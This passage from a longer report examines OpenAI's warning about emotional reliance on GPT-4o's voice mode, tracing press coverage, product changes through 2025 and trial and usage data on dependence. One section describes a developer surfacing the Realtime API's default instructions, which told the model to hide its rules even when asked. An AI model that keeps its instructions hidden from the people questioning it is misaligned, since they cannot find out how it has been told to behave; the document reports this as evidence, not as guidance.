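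Some press coverage was less cautious than the system card. The card said testers used language that "might indicate" a connection. Chapman's (2024) Agence France-Presse story, *OpenAI worries its ChatGPT AI voice may charm users*, described them as "lamenting aloud" that it was their last day, an emotion OpenAI had not described. Chapman also reported that socialising with AI could make people less adept at human relationships, whereas OpenAI had written only that they might need less human contact. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot* presented a possibility as something already happening. Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* attributed the medium persuasion rating particularly to audio, when it came from text, and added that the rating had prompted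 extra safety measures before release. This would have led readers to think OpenAI had done more about the voice than it had.

The most substantial criticism came from Blase Ur, a University of Chicago computer scientist who studies human-computer interaction. The New York Times interviewed him for a story reprinted as The Star's *Can you be emotionally reliant on an AI voice?* (2024). Ur thought OpenAI had found reasons for both comfort and concern, and he wasn't sure that its testing was enough. He pointed out that cars and aircraft go through extensive testing and outside validation against standards that experts and society have agreed on, while OpenAI was "kind of rushing forward" in an AI arms race. He also thought the company should have put safety first in the design instead of watching for problems during use. The timing worried him too, because he believed the pandemic had left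 many people emotionally fragile.

Ur's comparison with cars correctly identifies that OpenAI had no agreed standard for emotional reliance, either its own or anyone else's. But the comparison is a little unfair, because engineers can crash a car with a dummy inside before they sell it, while nobody can observe months of attachment without letting people use the product for months. A limited release is a reasonable way to study attachment if the company measures it while the group is small and is willing to stop. In its warning, OpenAI doesn't mention any measurement during the limited release or any result that would have delayed the wide one.

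Other comments were more general. Alon Yamin, who runs Copyleaks, which sells software that detects AI-written text, asked in Chapman's story whether it was time to pause and consider what the technology does to human relationships. Duffy quoted Liesel Sharabi, who studies technology and communication at Arizona State University and worried about people forming deep connections with a technology that keeps changing and might not last. Sharabi had spoken to CNN in June, before the card came out, about AI companionship in general. She anticipated a problem that OpenAI's warning did not mention, the loss users may feel when a company changes or withdraws a model they have become attached to.

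The tester's remark was still being cited two years after OpenAI published the system card. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, gives it as an example of users "conveying a sense of emotional connection with the model", omitting the system card's "might". The review uses the warning as evidence that people become attached to a voice, although OpenAI had offered only one ambiguous sentence from an unidentified speaker and a plan to find out more.

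## How the voice product changed from May 2024 to the end of 2025

OpenAI listed no mitigation for emotional reliance in the system card, but it could have added one without announcing it. If it did, the voice should have become less warm over time, or harder to talk to for hours. The product's release history allows a rough check, but OpenAI's release notes omit both the limited release of July 2024 and the wide release that September, so those dates come from the company's posts and press reports.

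### The demonstration and the Sky voice

The voice that OpenAI demonstrated on 13 May 2024 giggled and flirted. Altman encouraged the comparison with the film *Her* by posting the single word "her", as Willison noted that week. In late June, Engadget still called the voices "seductive".

OpenAI had wanted warm voices for ChatGPT since early 2023, when the company and its casting directors drew up criteria for them. *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) includes some of these criteria, among them an approachable voice that "inspires trust" and a warm, engaging and charismatic one. Actors sent in more than 400 auditions, reading scripts in which ChatGPT planned trips or chatted about a user's day. The casting team picked 14 of them, and OpenAI chose five, whose voices it called Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. Although OpenAI had chosen these voices partly for the trust they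 inspired, it later warned in the system card that a humanlike voice might make people trust the model too much.

Some users thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI in *Her*. According to OpenAI, Altman talked to Johansson in September 2023 about becoming a sixth voice, and she declined a week later. He contacted her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration. Her team raised concerns about Sky from 15 May. OpenAI says it withdrew the voice on 19 May, but Fortune (2024) reported the next day that the company was still "working to pause" it. Altman said that OpenAI had cast Sky's actress before approaching Johansson and had never intended a resemblance. The company did not add his approaches to Johansson to its published timeline until 22 May, three days after it first posted the page.

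Sky's removal changed the old Standard Voice Mode, because no customer had the new voice yet. The complaint was that Sky sounded like one actress, and OpenAI kept the four other voices, which had been cast to the same criteria. The public dispute with her over a flirtatious assistant also gave OpenAI a good reason to tone the voice down, separate from any concern about users becoming attached to it. If the voice did become cooler between May and July, either reason or both could explain it.

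### The June delay

Of the reasons OpenAI gave for postponing the limited release, only better refusal of "certain content" is clearly about safety. There may have been other reasons, since OpenAI introduced these with "for example" in its post, which 9to5Google (2024) reproduced.

The best clue to what "certain content" meant is in the launch statement five weeks later, quoted by VentureBeat, in which OpenAI wrote that it had added guardrails against requests for violent or copyrighted content. A model can refuse such requests, but refusals mostly don't address emotional reliance, because users don't ask ChatGPT to make them dependent. There is a small overlap, since the model could refuse a user's request to play their girlfriend.

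The red teaming ended in late June, just as OpenAI announced the delay. That timing is slight evidence of a link, and the testers' findings may well have contributed to the delay. But preparing the infrastructure for millions of users could have taken a month on its own.

### What the first users got

OpenAI limited users who got Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July to four preset voices, citing privacy. It said it banned singing to respect creators' rights, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode*. The company also blocked erotic and violent speech.

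Other limits affected how long and how personal a conversation could become. Velasco, in *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Anticipated Natural Voice Upgrade For ChatGPT*, reported that the voice had a daily limit and could not use memories or custom instructions, which are users' standing notes on how ChatGPT should respond. The app warned users when three minutes remained, then returned them to Standard Voice Mode when the time ran out. Digital Trends adds that the new voice could recall earlier conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, but not typed chats. This may only mean that people could resume an old voice conversation.

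Reviewers found the product much less playful than the demonstration. In Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*, the tester asked for a song, and the voice replied that it couldn't sing or hum. Nerds Chalk's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode Review* found it expressive but "censored to the point of being unusable at times", and reported that it would not flirt because OpenAI didn't allow it.

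If Nerds Chalk is right about flirting, the refusals are the closest thing in the early product to a mitigation for emotional reliance. But OpenAI mentioned no rule against flirting in its launch statement or in the card's list of mitigations. The filter on erotic speech, or training the model to be slightly more businesslike, could have produced the same refusals. The voice also kept much of what made it sound human. Digital Trends describes it pausing for breath and imitating laughter.

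OpenAI planned to train its models on audio from the limited release unless users opted out. It was therefore already collecting recordings that it could have searched for remarks like its testers', made by users who had no professional reason to make them.

### The wide release and the default instructions

OpenAI released the mode widely eight weeks later, on 24 September, adding memory, custom instructions, better accents and five more voices. Data Phoenix lists the new voices as Arbor, Maple, Sol, Spruce and Vale, which brought the total to nine. It also notes that the mode still lacked the ability, demonstrated in May, to see through the phone's camera.

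In October 2024 OpenAI offered similar speech technology to outside developers through its Realtime API, an interface that connects their software to the model. A developer who connected without supplying any instructions found that the API returned a default set, and posted it on OpenAI's forum under the title *Realtime API reveal internal Intructions*. The session in the post was due to expire on 6 October, so OpenAI was using these instructions about two months after it published the system card.

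The instructions tell the model, "Act like a human, but remember that you aren't a human" and that it can't do human things in the real world. Its voice and personality should be "warm and engaging, with a lively and playful tone". They also tell it to talk quickly and not to refer to these rules, even if asked about them.

Telling the model to remember that it isn't human could reduce anthropomorphism. A model that follows this instruction shouldn't offer to meet a user for coffee or claim to have had a tiring day. But the instruction only covers what the model claims about itself, and the model is still asked to have a human manner in everything it does.

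These instructions were defaults that developers could replace, and ChatGPT may have run on different ones. They are still useful evidence because OpenAI wrote them for no particular product, so they probably reflect how it thought a good voice should sound in general. OpenAI could easily have used them to ask for a little more reserve.

OpenAI could change the voice's tone through written instructions, without retraining the model. Its later guide for developers advises them to adjust a voice's warmth and formality this way, and to prefer neutral precision in regulated fields. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI used instructions alone to make Advanced Voice Mode more emotionally distant and professional than the ChatGPT default for one group of participants, and more engaging for another.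 Some participants heard Sol, one of the voices added in September 2024, so the trial must have come after the wide release. By the time the study came out in March 2025, OpenAI had already tried the more distant version on hundreds of people.

### Memory

Memory is the most important of the September additions because OpenAI had named it in the system card as adding to dependence. Advanced Voice Mode did not have ChatGPT's memory feature when OpenAI published that warning, but gained it 47 days later.

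ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts that come up in conversation, such as a daughter's name or a fear of flying, and ChatGPT draws on them in later chats. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024 and gave it to Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea on 29 April, two weeks before it demonstrated the new voice. The voice launched without memory, probably because OpenAI hadn't finished connecting the two. OpenAI may instead have left memory out because of the concern about dependence, but it published no study or safeguard between August and September that would explain a change of mind.

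By May 2025, ChatGPT could draw on subscribers' past chats as well as saved facts. OpenAI turned this on automatically for subscribers who already used memory, except in Europe, where it was off by default. In June, free users got a version that drew on their recent conversations. In October, OpenAI began automatically ranking subscribers' saved facts, partly by how recent they were and how often the user talked about the subject. If someone talked about their divorce every night, ChatGPT would therefore keep using what it had saved about the divorce.

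It is unclear from the release notes how much of this applied to spoken conversations, though Phang and colleagues describe Advanced Voice Mode as supporting ChatGPT's memory. Where it did apply, it could have strengthened attachment. A spoken question about how a user's job interview went sounds caring, and ChatGPT can produce one only if it has stored a note of the interview. Memory also makes it harder to switch to a rival, because a person who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their family would have to start again from nothing.

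Much of what ChatGPT's memory stores is probably mundane. It saves people from repeating that they are vegetarian or that they write in a particular programming language, and they can switch it off. The 2025 trial could not show whether memory makes people more dependent, because participants had it enabled whether they typed or talked. OpenAI could have directly tested its system card's claim about memory by turning the feature off for a randomly chosen group.

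Custom instructions seem less important. Phang and colleagues used software that flags emotional content in conversations to compare heavy voice users who had written custom instructions with those who had not. They found no meaningful difference in how often emotional content appeared.

### More expression and more hours in 2025

OpenAI's next changes gave the voice more personality. In December 2024, it let all logged-in users talk to Santa, and reset the advanced voice limit for each user's first Santa chat. On 1 April 2025, it added an irreverent character called Monday, in voice and text, which it withdrew a month later as planned. People are more likely to anthropomorphize a voice with a name and a temperament than a plain one, though both characters were jokes and neither lasted long enough for many people to form a bond with it.

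Early in 2025, OpenAI also made the voice less likely to interrupt. Neowin's *OpenAI announces new improvements for ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reported that users could now pause to gather their thoughts. The default settings that developers received in October 2024 treated half a second of silence as the end of a turn, which suggests how quickly the software had been cutting in. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode just got a free upgrade* expected the change to make the model feel much more conversational. The change is hard to object to, because people who speak slowly or are looking for a word need it most.

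The update of 7 June 2025 is more relevant to the warning because OpenAI advertised "more fluid and human-like" interactions as an improvement. In its release notes, it promised paying users a voice with subtler intonation, realistic pauses and emphasis, and better expression of certain emotions, including empathy and sarcasm. Free users got the same upgrade on 17 July. Ten months before the June update, OpenAI had written in the system card that a "human-like, high-fidelity voice" might worsen misplaced trust.

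OpenAI listed known limitations of the June update, including that the voice might vary unexpectedly in pitch and occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The list did not include emotional reliance. The release notes also give no reason for choosing a more expressive voice over the more distant one OpenAI had used in its own trial. The company may have had a sound reason, since the trial's findings about the two voices were complicated.

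OpenAI then let people talk for much longer. Nerds Chalk's early review put the limits at 15 minutes a month for free users and an hour a day for Plus subscribers. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI gave free users hours each day and Plus subscribers near-unlimited use, to make the voice "more accessible and useful for everyone". This removed the limits for most subscribers. The limits had probably existed because speech is expensive to run, but they were also the only part of the product that stopped someone from talking to it all evening.

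Some safety work on ChatGPT may not have reached voice mode. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its main text model at the time, to recognise signs of distress more accurately and point people to crisis resources. But as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* reported in November, paying users' voice sessions still began on GPT-4o and switched to a smaller version once their GPT-4o time ran out. Updating GPT-5 Instant would not by itself have changed how those models answered someone in distress. OpenAI could have updated the voice models separately, but its release notes for these months mention only better quality and less delay in the smaller one.

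### The attempt to retire Standard Voice Mode

On 7 August, the day it lifted the limits, OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard Voice Mode in 30 days (6 September) to "simplify the experience". On 9 September, the company wrote that it had heard Standard Voice "is special to some folks" and would keep it while working on their complaints about the new mode. Standard Voice lasted through 2025 and well into 2026.

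Some users asked OpenAI to keep Standard Voice, even though its replacement was more expressive and sounded more like a person. This complicates the warning because it suggests that a humanlike voice isn't the main cause of attachment. These users may have preferred Standard Voice's answers, which came from a text model, or they may just have been used to it. Either way, people can become fond of a fairly mechanical voice if they talk to it for long enough.

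Some objections to the retirement of Standard Voice were practical rather than sentimental. In two discussion titles from September 2025, listed on the OpenAI forum page *Advanced Voice Mode Support in Custom GPTs*, users complained that it would break subscribers' workflows and leave users without workable alternatives. The system card's remark about memory and tasks seems to cover this practical dependence too. OpenAI's description of Standard Voice as "special" suggests that it had heard both kinds of objection.

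OpenAI had given in to similar user pressure for warmth and continuity a few weeks earlier. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default text model on 7 August, and five days later it put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. On 15 August, it made GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too reserved.

### Checking the changes against the warning

The table applies the three checks of timing, relevance to reliance and stated reason to each change. Every change passes on timing, so the last column gives only the results of the other two checks.

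| Change | Reason OpenAI gave | Likely effect on reliance | Did the warning cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky voice withdrawn, May 2024 | Respect for Johansson's concerns | Very small | No, it addressed a different problem |
| Limited release delayed, June 2024 | Refusal of certain content, user experience, capacity | None that lasted | Unlikely, but the wording is vague |
| Preset voices only, July 2024 | Privacy | Very small | No, it addressed a different problem |
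| No singing, July 2024 | Creators' rights | Slightly lower | No, it addressed a different problem |
| Erotic and violent speech blocked, July 2024 | Such speech may be more evocative or harmful aloud | Lower for romantic attachment | No, it addressed a different problem |
| No flirting, as one reviewer reported, 2024 | None | Lower for romantic attachment | Possible but unproven |
| No memory and short daily limits, July 2024 | None tied to safety | Lower while they lasted | Possible but unproven |
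| Memory, custom instructions and five more voices, September 2024 | Presented as improvements | Higher, mainly because of memory | No, it went the other way |
| Fewer interruptions, early 2025 | Time for users to think | Slightly higher | No, it went the other way |
| More expressive voice, June and July 2025 | More natural and humanlike speech | Higher | No, it went the other way |
| Much longer use, August 2025 | Wider access and usefulness | Higher | No, it went the other way |
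| Standard Voice Mode kept, September 2025 | Feedback from its users | Unclear | No, OpenAI was responding to complaints |
| Parents can turn off voice and memory, September 2025 | Help for families in guiding use | Lower for some teenagers | Possible but unproven |
| Voice moved into the chat window, November 2025 | Requests for more flexibility | Unclear | No, it addressed a different problem |

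No change to the voice passes all three checks. Break reminders come closer, but OpenAI added them to ChatGPT as a whole, and they did not alter the voice.

Of the changes with no proven link to the system card's warning, the parental controls have the strongest case for one. Introduced on 29 September 2025, they let a parent turn off voice and memory and set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. These options closely match the card's concerns about voice and memory. But OpenAI announced them as a way to help families guide how ChatGPT works in their homes, alongside a switch for image generation, which has little to do with attachment. The controls work only if the parent and teenager agree to link their accounts, and adults got no equivalent limit.

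In November 2025, OpenAI moved voice into the chat window. Until then, users had talked to ChatGPT on a separate screen, a bit like making a phone call. Now the words appeared as text while the voice spoke, alongside maps, pictures and weather forecasts, though users could restore the old screen in the settings. This change is harder to classify, because it may make the voice feel more like software and less like a companion, but it also makes starting a conversation easier.

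### Towards the risk or away from it

After July 2024, OpenAI mostly moved the voice towards what it had warned about. The company gave the voice a memory, made it better at expressing empathy and let people use it for hours. OpenAI's own announcements describe these changes, so the evidence for them is fairly solid. They don't show that users became more dependent, since that would also require the warning to have been right about voice. Some of the changes, such as better translation and fewer interruptions, simply improved a speech tool, and a company worried about attachment could still reasonably have made them.

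A more favourable reading is that the limits OpenAI set at launch helped users, even if OpenAI set them for other reasons. A voice that refuses erotic requests and doesn't flirt is a poor substitute for a lover, so the limits probably prevented some attachments of the kind in *Her*.

OpenAI's content filters did not address the kind of connection it had reported. "This is our last day together" is neither erotic nor violent, and a warm reply to it would have passed every filter OpenAI described. The filters also applied to what people said in a conversation, whereas in the system card OpenAI was concerned about what might build up over many ordinary conversations. The July limits relevant to that concern were the lack of a memory feature and the daily allowance. OpenAI added memory within eight weeks and removed most of the daily limit within about a year.

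How favourable the history looks also depends on where it starts. The voice that customers got in July 2024 was restrained compared with the flirtatious demonstration in May, but by the end of 2025 it was more expressive and remembered more than it had in July. If the testers' remarks led OpenAI to redesign anything, it most likely did so in the eleven weeks between the demonstration and the limited release, when it also had Johansson's complaint as a reason to tone the voice down.

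## What experiments and usage data show about voice and reliance

OpenAI did two studies with the MIT Media Lab. One was a month-long experiment in which people talked or typed to ChatGPT, and the other was an analysis of how OpenAI's customers used voice mode. OpenAI published the findings on 21 March 2025 in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*.

The experiment comes close to testing the warning directly. If a humanlike voice makes people more reliant than text does, people who talk to ChatGPT for a month should end up more dependent on it than similar people who type.

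### Four weeks of talking or typing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day randomised controlled trial, in which the researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial and earned $100. Each participant got a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day.

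A third of them typed to ordinary ChatGPT, a third talked to a more distant version of Advanced Voice Mode that the researchers called "neutral", and a third talked to an "engaging" version. The researchers also varied the topic. Some participants got a personal question every day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

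The main measure relevant to the warning is a questionnaire on emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5. It covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. Participants also answered questions about loneliness, contact with other people and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

The comparison between voice and text has several weaknesses. The text group had ChatGPT's default personality, while both voice groups had a personality that OpenAI wrote for the trial, so any difference could come from the instructions instead of the sound. People in the voice groups could also type, because OpenAI had no way to prevent it. More than 60% of the people recruited did not finish. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which is mildly reassuring, but the results exclude anyone who disliked a voice enough to quit.

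### The result published in March

The March paper contradicted the warning. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower on dependence than those who typed, and those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower. These differences are small. On a questionnaire with nine questions, lowering one answer by one point lowers the score by 0.11.

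The more expressive voice also did no worse than the distant one, so the results don't support making a voice more distant to reduce reliance. If anything, the expressive voice did slightly better, especially among people who were already dependent. By the paper's estimates, someone who started at the bottom of the dependence scale would finish about 0.06 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and someone who started at 3 would finish about 0.3 points lower.

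Fang and colleagues added that the advantages of voice shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. Their appendix supports this better for some outcomes than for others. As daily use rose, people with the neutral voice reported less contact with others and more problematic use than people who typed for the same amount of time. The corresponding change in emotional dependence was small for the neutral voice and almost zero for the engaging one, and neither was statistically significant.

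ChatGPT's wording may partly explain the better scores with voice. The researchers used software to label its messages, and 47% of default ChatGPT's typed replies were classed as empathetic, compared with 43% of replies from the voice instructed to be engaging and 29% from the neutral voice. The software analyzed only transcripts, so it could not detect warmth conveyed only by tone.

### Why it matters to hold time constant

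The figures of 0.07 and 0.11 apply to people with equal daily use, but the groups' use differed. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for those with the neutral voice and 6.16 for those with the engaging voice. Longer use was associated with more dependence, with a reported figure of 0.10.

Voice may produce less dependence per minute of use but also lead people to use ChatGPT for longer. The March analysis held time constant, so it measured only the first effect and can't establish whether voice increases or decreases dependence overall.

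The units of that 0.10 determine whether the second path outweighs the first. If it were 0.10 points of dependence for each extra minute a day, the engaging voice's 1.81 extra minutes would add about 0.18 points, more than cancelling its 0.11 advantage over text.

The appendix rules this reading out because it labels daily time as "Z-scored", meaning it was measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's usage varied. The confidence intervals in the comparison of daily use imply that one standard deviation was about 2.7 minutes. The engaging voice therefore added about 0.68 of a standard deviation. At the appendix's more exact figure of 0.106 points per standard deviation, that corresponds to about 0.07 points of dependence.

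| Compared with text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Extra use per day | 1.21 minutes | 1.81 minutes |
| Extra use in standard deviations | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Dependence that goes with the extra use | +0.048 | +0.072 |
| Difference in dependence at equal use | −0.074 | −0.114 |
| Both paths together | −0.026 | −0.042 |

On these figures, the extra time cancels almost two thirds of voice's advantage. The remaining difference is small enough that chance could easily produce it in groups of about 330 people.

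The sum shows how the paths could offset each other, but not that they did. The researchers randomly assigned who got a voice, but participants decided how long to use it. Some people may have used ChatGPT more because they were becoming attached. Phang and colleagues found that participants with less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so some of the heavy users differed from the others before the trial began. If the extra minutes caused no dependence, the figures in the third row of the table should be zero.

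Holding time constant can also bias the comparison. Six minutes a day was about average for people using the engaging voice but well above average for people using text, so comparing the two groups at six minutes compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen text users are more prone to attachment, voice will seem to protect against attachment even if it has no effect.

Voice users may also have spent more time simply because listening to a reply takes longer than reading it. That can't easily explain why people used the engaging voice for 0.6 minutes a day longer than the neutral one, since both groups were listening. Participants were assigned a voice at random, so the more expressive personality probably did cause the longer use, although its replies may just have been longer.

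### The October revision

In October 2025, the same team revised the paper and replaced its main result. The new abstract, in Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more still had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version of it they used.

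Two features of the March analysis may explain the change. First, it adjusted for time spent, and the advantage of voice mostly disappears when the extra minutes are counted as part of its effect. Second, it appears to contain a counting error. The table lists 981 observations, but its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of data points minus the number of quantities estimated) are 4,896, which fits 4,905 rows of data, or five for each participant.

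Each person had only one final dependence score, so entering it five times makes the estimates look more than twice as precise as they are. The study of synthetic voices and meals seems to contain the same kind of mistake. If each participant counts once, the p-value is about 0.10 for the neutral voice's advantage, which is not significant by the usual standard, and about 0.01 for the engaging voice's. With two voices and four outcomes, at least one result as strong as the engaging voice's would occur by chance fairly often.

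Another analysis in the March paper had already given reason for caution. Accounting for the same people answering every week, Fang and colleagues estimated differences in dependence of 0.02 for the neutral voice and 0.05 for the engaging one. Neither was significant, even with time held constant.

The link between heavy use and dependence is much stronger. It remains highly significant when each participant counts only once, and it is the part of the March findings that Fang and colleagues kept. The researchers also associate dependence and problematic use with higher trust in the chatbot and with social attraction to it (roughly, seeing it as a potential friend). These are also correlations, but they fit the earlier survey of Replika users.

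When OpenAI made Advanced Voice Mode more expressive in June 2025, the best evidence it had did not suggest that an expressive voice made people more dependent than a reserved one. Its decision that August to give subscribers near-unlimited voice is harder to defend, because it had known since at least March that the heaviest users were the ones who reported dependence. It did not know whether heavy use caused dependence or the reverse, and it published no study of what removing the limit would do.

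### What the trial could have missed

The trial's finding of no significant effect does not rule out a small one. With about 330 people in each group, the trial would probably have detected a difference of an eighth of a point on the dependence scale, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that voice made one participant in a hundred badly dependent, raising their scores by two points, and did not affect anyone else. The group's average would rise by only 0.02 points, far too little to detect in the trial. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that effects on a small population may disappear in averages, and encourage researchers to study the heaviest users instead.

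The timing of the first measurement could also have hidden an effect. The researchers asked about loneliness and social contact at the start of the study, but first asked about dependence at the end of week one, after participants had used the chatbot. They then looked at how scores had changed by week four. If the voice made people more dependent within days, the week-one score would already include much of that effect, and the analysis would largely subtract it. About 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice before, so its novelty would have been strongest in the first week.

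Four weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop. Participants' dependence scores averaged 1.45 at the start, on a scale whose minimum is 1, and most used the chatbot for little more than the five minutes a day they had agreed to. They were doing a daily task for $100, which is very different from opening the app at midnight because nobody else is awake.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT itself makes people lonelier or more sociable. Across all groups, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can still compare voice with text, since both groups used ChatGPT.

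*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot for 21 days with people who played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. However, participants who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. This roughly fits OpenAI's warning that anthropomorphism could lead to social effects. But the study did not compare voice with text, so it does not show whether a voice makes people anthropomorphize a chatbot more.

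The findings also depend on which outcome is measured. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI. That study had 981 participants and the same three kinds of topic, so it is almost certainly the same trial. Daily conversations made participants more inclined to talk to AI about personal matters and less inclined to talk to humans about them, but only when the conversations were personal.

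This is consistent with the finding of no significant effect on dependence, because a person can come to prefer telling ChatGPT about a quarrel without feeling distressed when it is unavailable. The change also resembles OpenAI's prediction in the system card that users might need other people less. But the change depends on the subject of the conversation, and people can also discuss their marriage by typing, so it gives no reason to single out the voice.

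### Emotional talk among ChatGPT's customers

The usage data seem at first to support the warning much better. Phang and colleagues compared 398,707 typed and spoken conversations from October and November 2024. To protect privacy, they used a language model instead of human readers to check, for example, whether the user in each conversation had expressed affection, sought support or attributed human qualities to ChatGPT, and whether ChatGPT had used a pet name like "honey".

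Within weeks of the wide release, most of these emotional cues were three to ten times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones.

The list of cues came partly from the red teaming of GPT-4o, so OpenAI's staff were searching customers' conversations partly for the kinds of things testers had said to the voice in the spring of 2024. Phang and colleagues also started with the hypothesis that real-time speech was more likely than text to encourage emotional use, which is close to the concern in the system card. The studies are the clearest case so far of a testing effect, because they came after the concern arose, addressed it and cited it.

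However, emotional cues were slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode than in Advanced Voice Mode. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the advanced mode's laughter, quick replies and responsive tone drew people into emotional conversations.

Phang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people had not yet got used to Advanced Voice Mode, which was only weeks old for most of them. There are other possible explanations. Standard Voice read out a text model's answers, and in the trial the text version of ChatGPT used the most empathetic wording. People who had talked to the old voice for a year may also have had little reason to switch. At the least, speaking aloud appears from these figures to have gone with emotional talk whether or not the voice was very humanlike.

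Counting cues by conversation has a weakness too. A longer conversation gives the software more chances to flag a cue, correctly or by mistake. People who talk tend to ask one thing at a time, while people who type may put several questions in one message. The true gap in emotional content may therefore be somewhat smaller than the gap in raw rates, though this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

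### The heaviest users

Phang and colleagues also studied heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode over three months. Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on a given day joined the group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The group had about 6,000 users after the researchers removed people who mostly spoke other languages.

Even in this group, emotional conversation was concentrated in a small minority. For most cues, the majority of heavy users showed them rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Among the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Heavy voice use alone is therefore a poor sign of attachment, since many of these people may have been using it to practise Spanish or dictate notes.

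In the system card, OpenAI had asked how such effects develop over longer periods. For each heavy user with at least 14 days of activity, the researchers fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that contained a given cue. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, so the typical heavy user did not become steadily more emotional with ChatGPT. A small number did, but the data can't show whether the voice caused the change or whether it came from an event such as a divorce or a bereavement.

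A survey had similar results. In mid-November 2024, OpenAI received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group agreed. Among about 400 people whose answers the researchers could match with enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to show more of the emotional cues, which suggests that the cues the software detected reflected how people felt about ChatGPT.

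The survey can't settle the question about voice because everyone in it used Advanced Voice Mode, so there was no text-only group for comparison. OpenAI also showed the survey only on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. People who mainly talked to ChatGPT on their phones may never have seen the survey.

### Why the two studies disagree

In the usage data, spoken conversations were far more emotional than typed ones. In the trial, which randomly assigned participants to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led participants to show more emotional cues. They think the difference arises because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

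An invented example shows how large a gap can arise just from people choosing voice for certain conversations. Imagine 1,000 conversations, of which 40 are emotional, and suppose that voice has no effect on what anyone says. People hold 16 of the emotional conversations aloud, because it is hard to type while crying, but only 80 of the other 960. One in six spoken conversations is then emotional, compared with about one in 38 typed ones. The rate is about six times as high for voice, which is in the middle of the range that Phang and colleagues found.

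The trial is better evidence about the voice's effect on a typical person, since random assignment removes this kind of sorting. But it captures less of what OpenAI was worried about, because a study that assigns people a voice and a topic includes few lonely people who discover the voice, like it and choose to return every night. Phang and colleagues expected their design to dampen emotional use for this reason.

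Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that choice changes the experience. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather share an emotional event with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. They rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had preferred the AI. Yet after talking to the AI, even those who had preferred a human were more willing to choose an AI next time. An experiment that ignores choice may therefore underestimate how much some people like the chatbot. People who never sought emotional support from a chatbot may also come to want it after trying it.

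Among participants who could talk about anything, those with the engaging voice were significantly more likely to use ChatGPT for casual conversation and small talk. The engaging voice with no set topic was also the most common combination among the top tenth of participants by total use. This is the best support for the warning in either study, because the voices were assigned at random. But it supports only a narrower claim than OpenAI's, that a warm voice gets people to chat more and for longer. The trial found only a correlation between chatting and dependence.

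The right safeguard for OpenAI to use depends on which explanation is correct. If the voice creates attachment, changing the voice should reduce it. If voice mode instead attracts people who already want company, a colder voice may send them back to typing, or to a companion app, with the same needs. A safeguard for them would have to respond to how they use ChatGPT, for example by detecting when their conversations become longer and more exclusive, and it would be useful in text as well as in voice.

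### How many people, and whether they need a voice

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Phang and colleagues put the number of weekly users at more than 400 million in early 2025, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people.

The estimate also helps explain why the trial found so little. At that rate, a group of 981 people would include one or two with heightened attachment in any week, and comparing averages could not show whether voice had made them worse off. Researchers would have to seek out such people, as Phang and colleagues did with heavy users, or run a trial many times larger.

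OpenAI's figure depends on how the company distinguished fondness from worrying attachment, and it covers ChatGPT as a whole, without separating people who talk from people who type. The figure is also weekly, so the share affected over a year would be higher if different people go through periods of attachment at different times.

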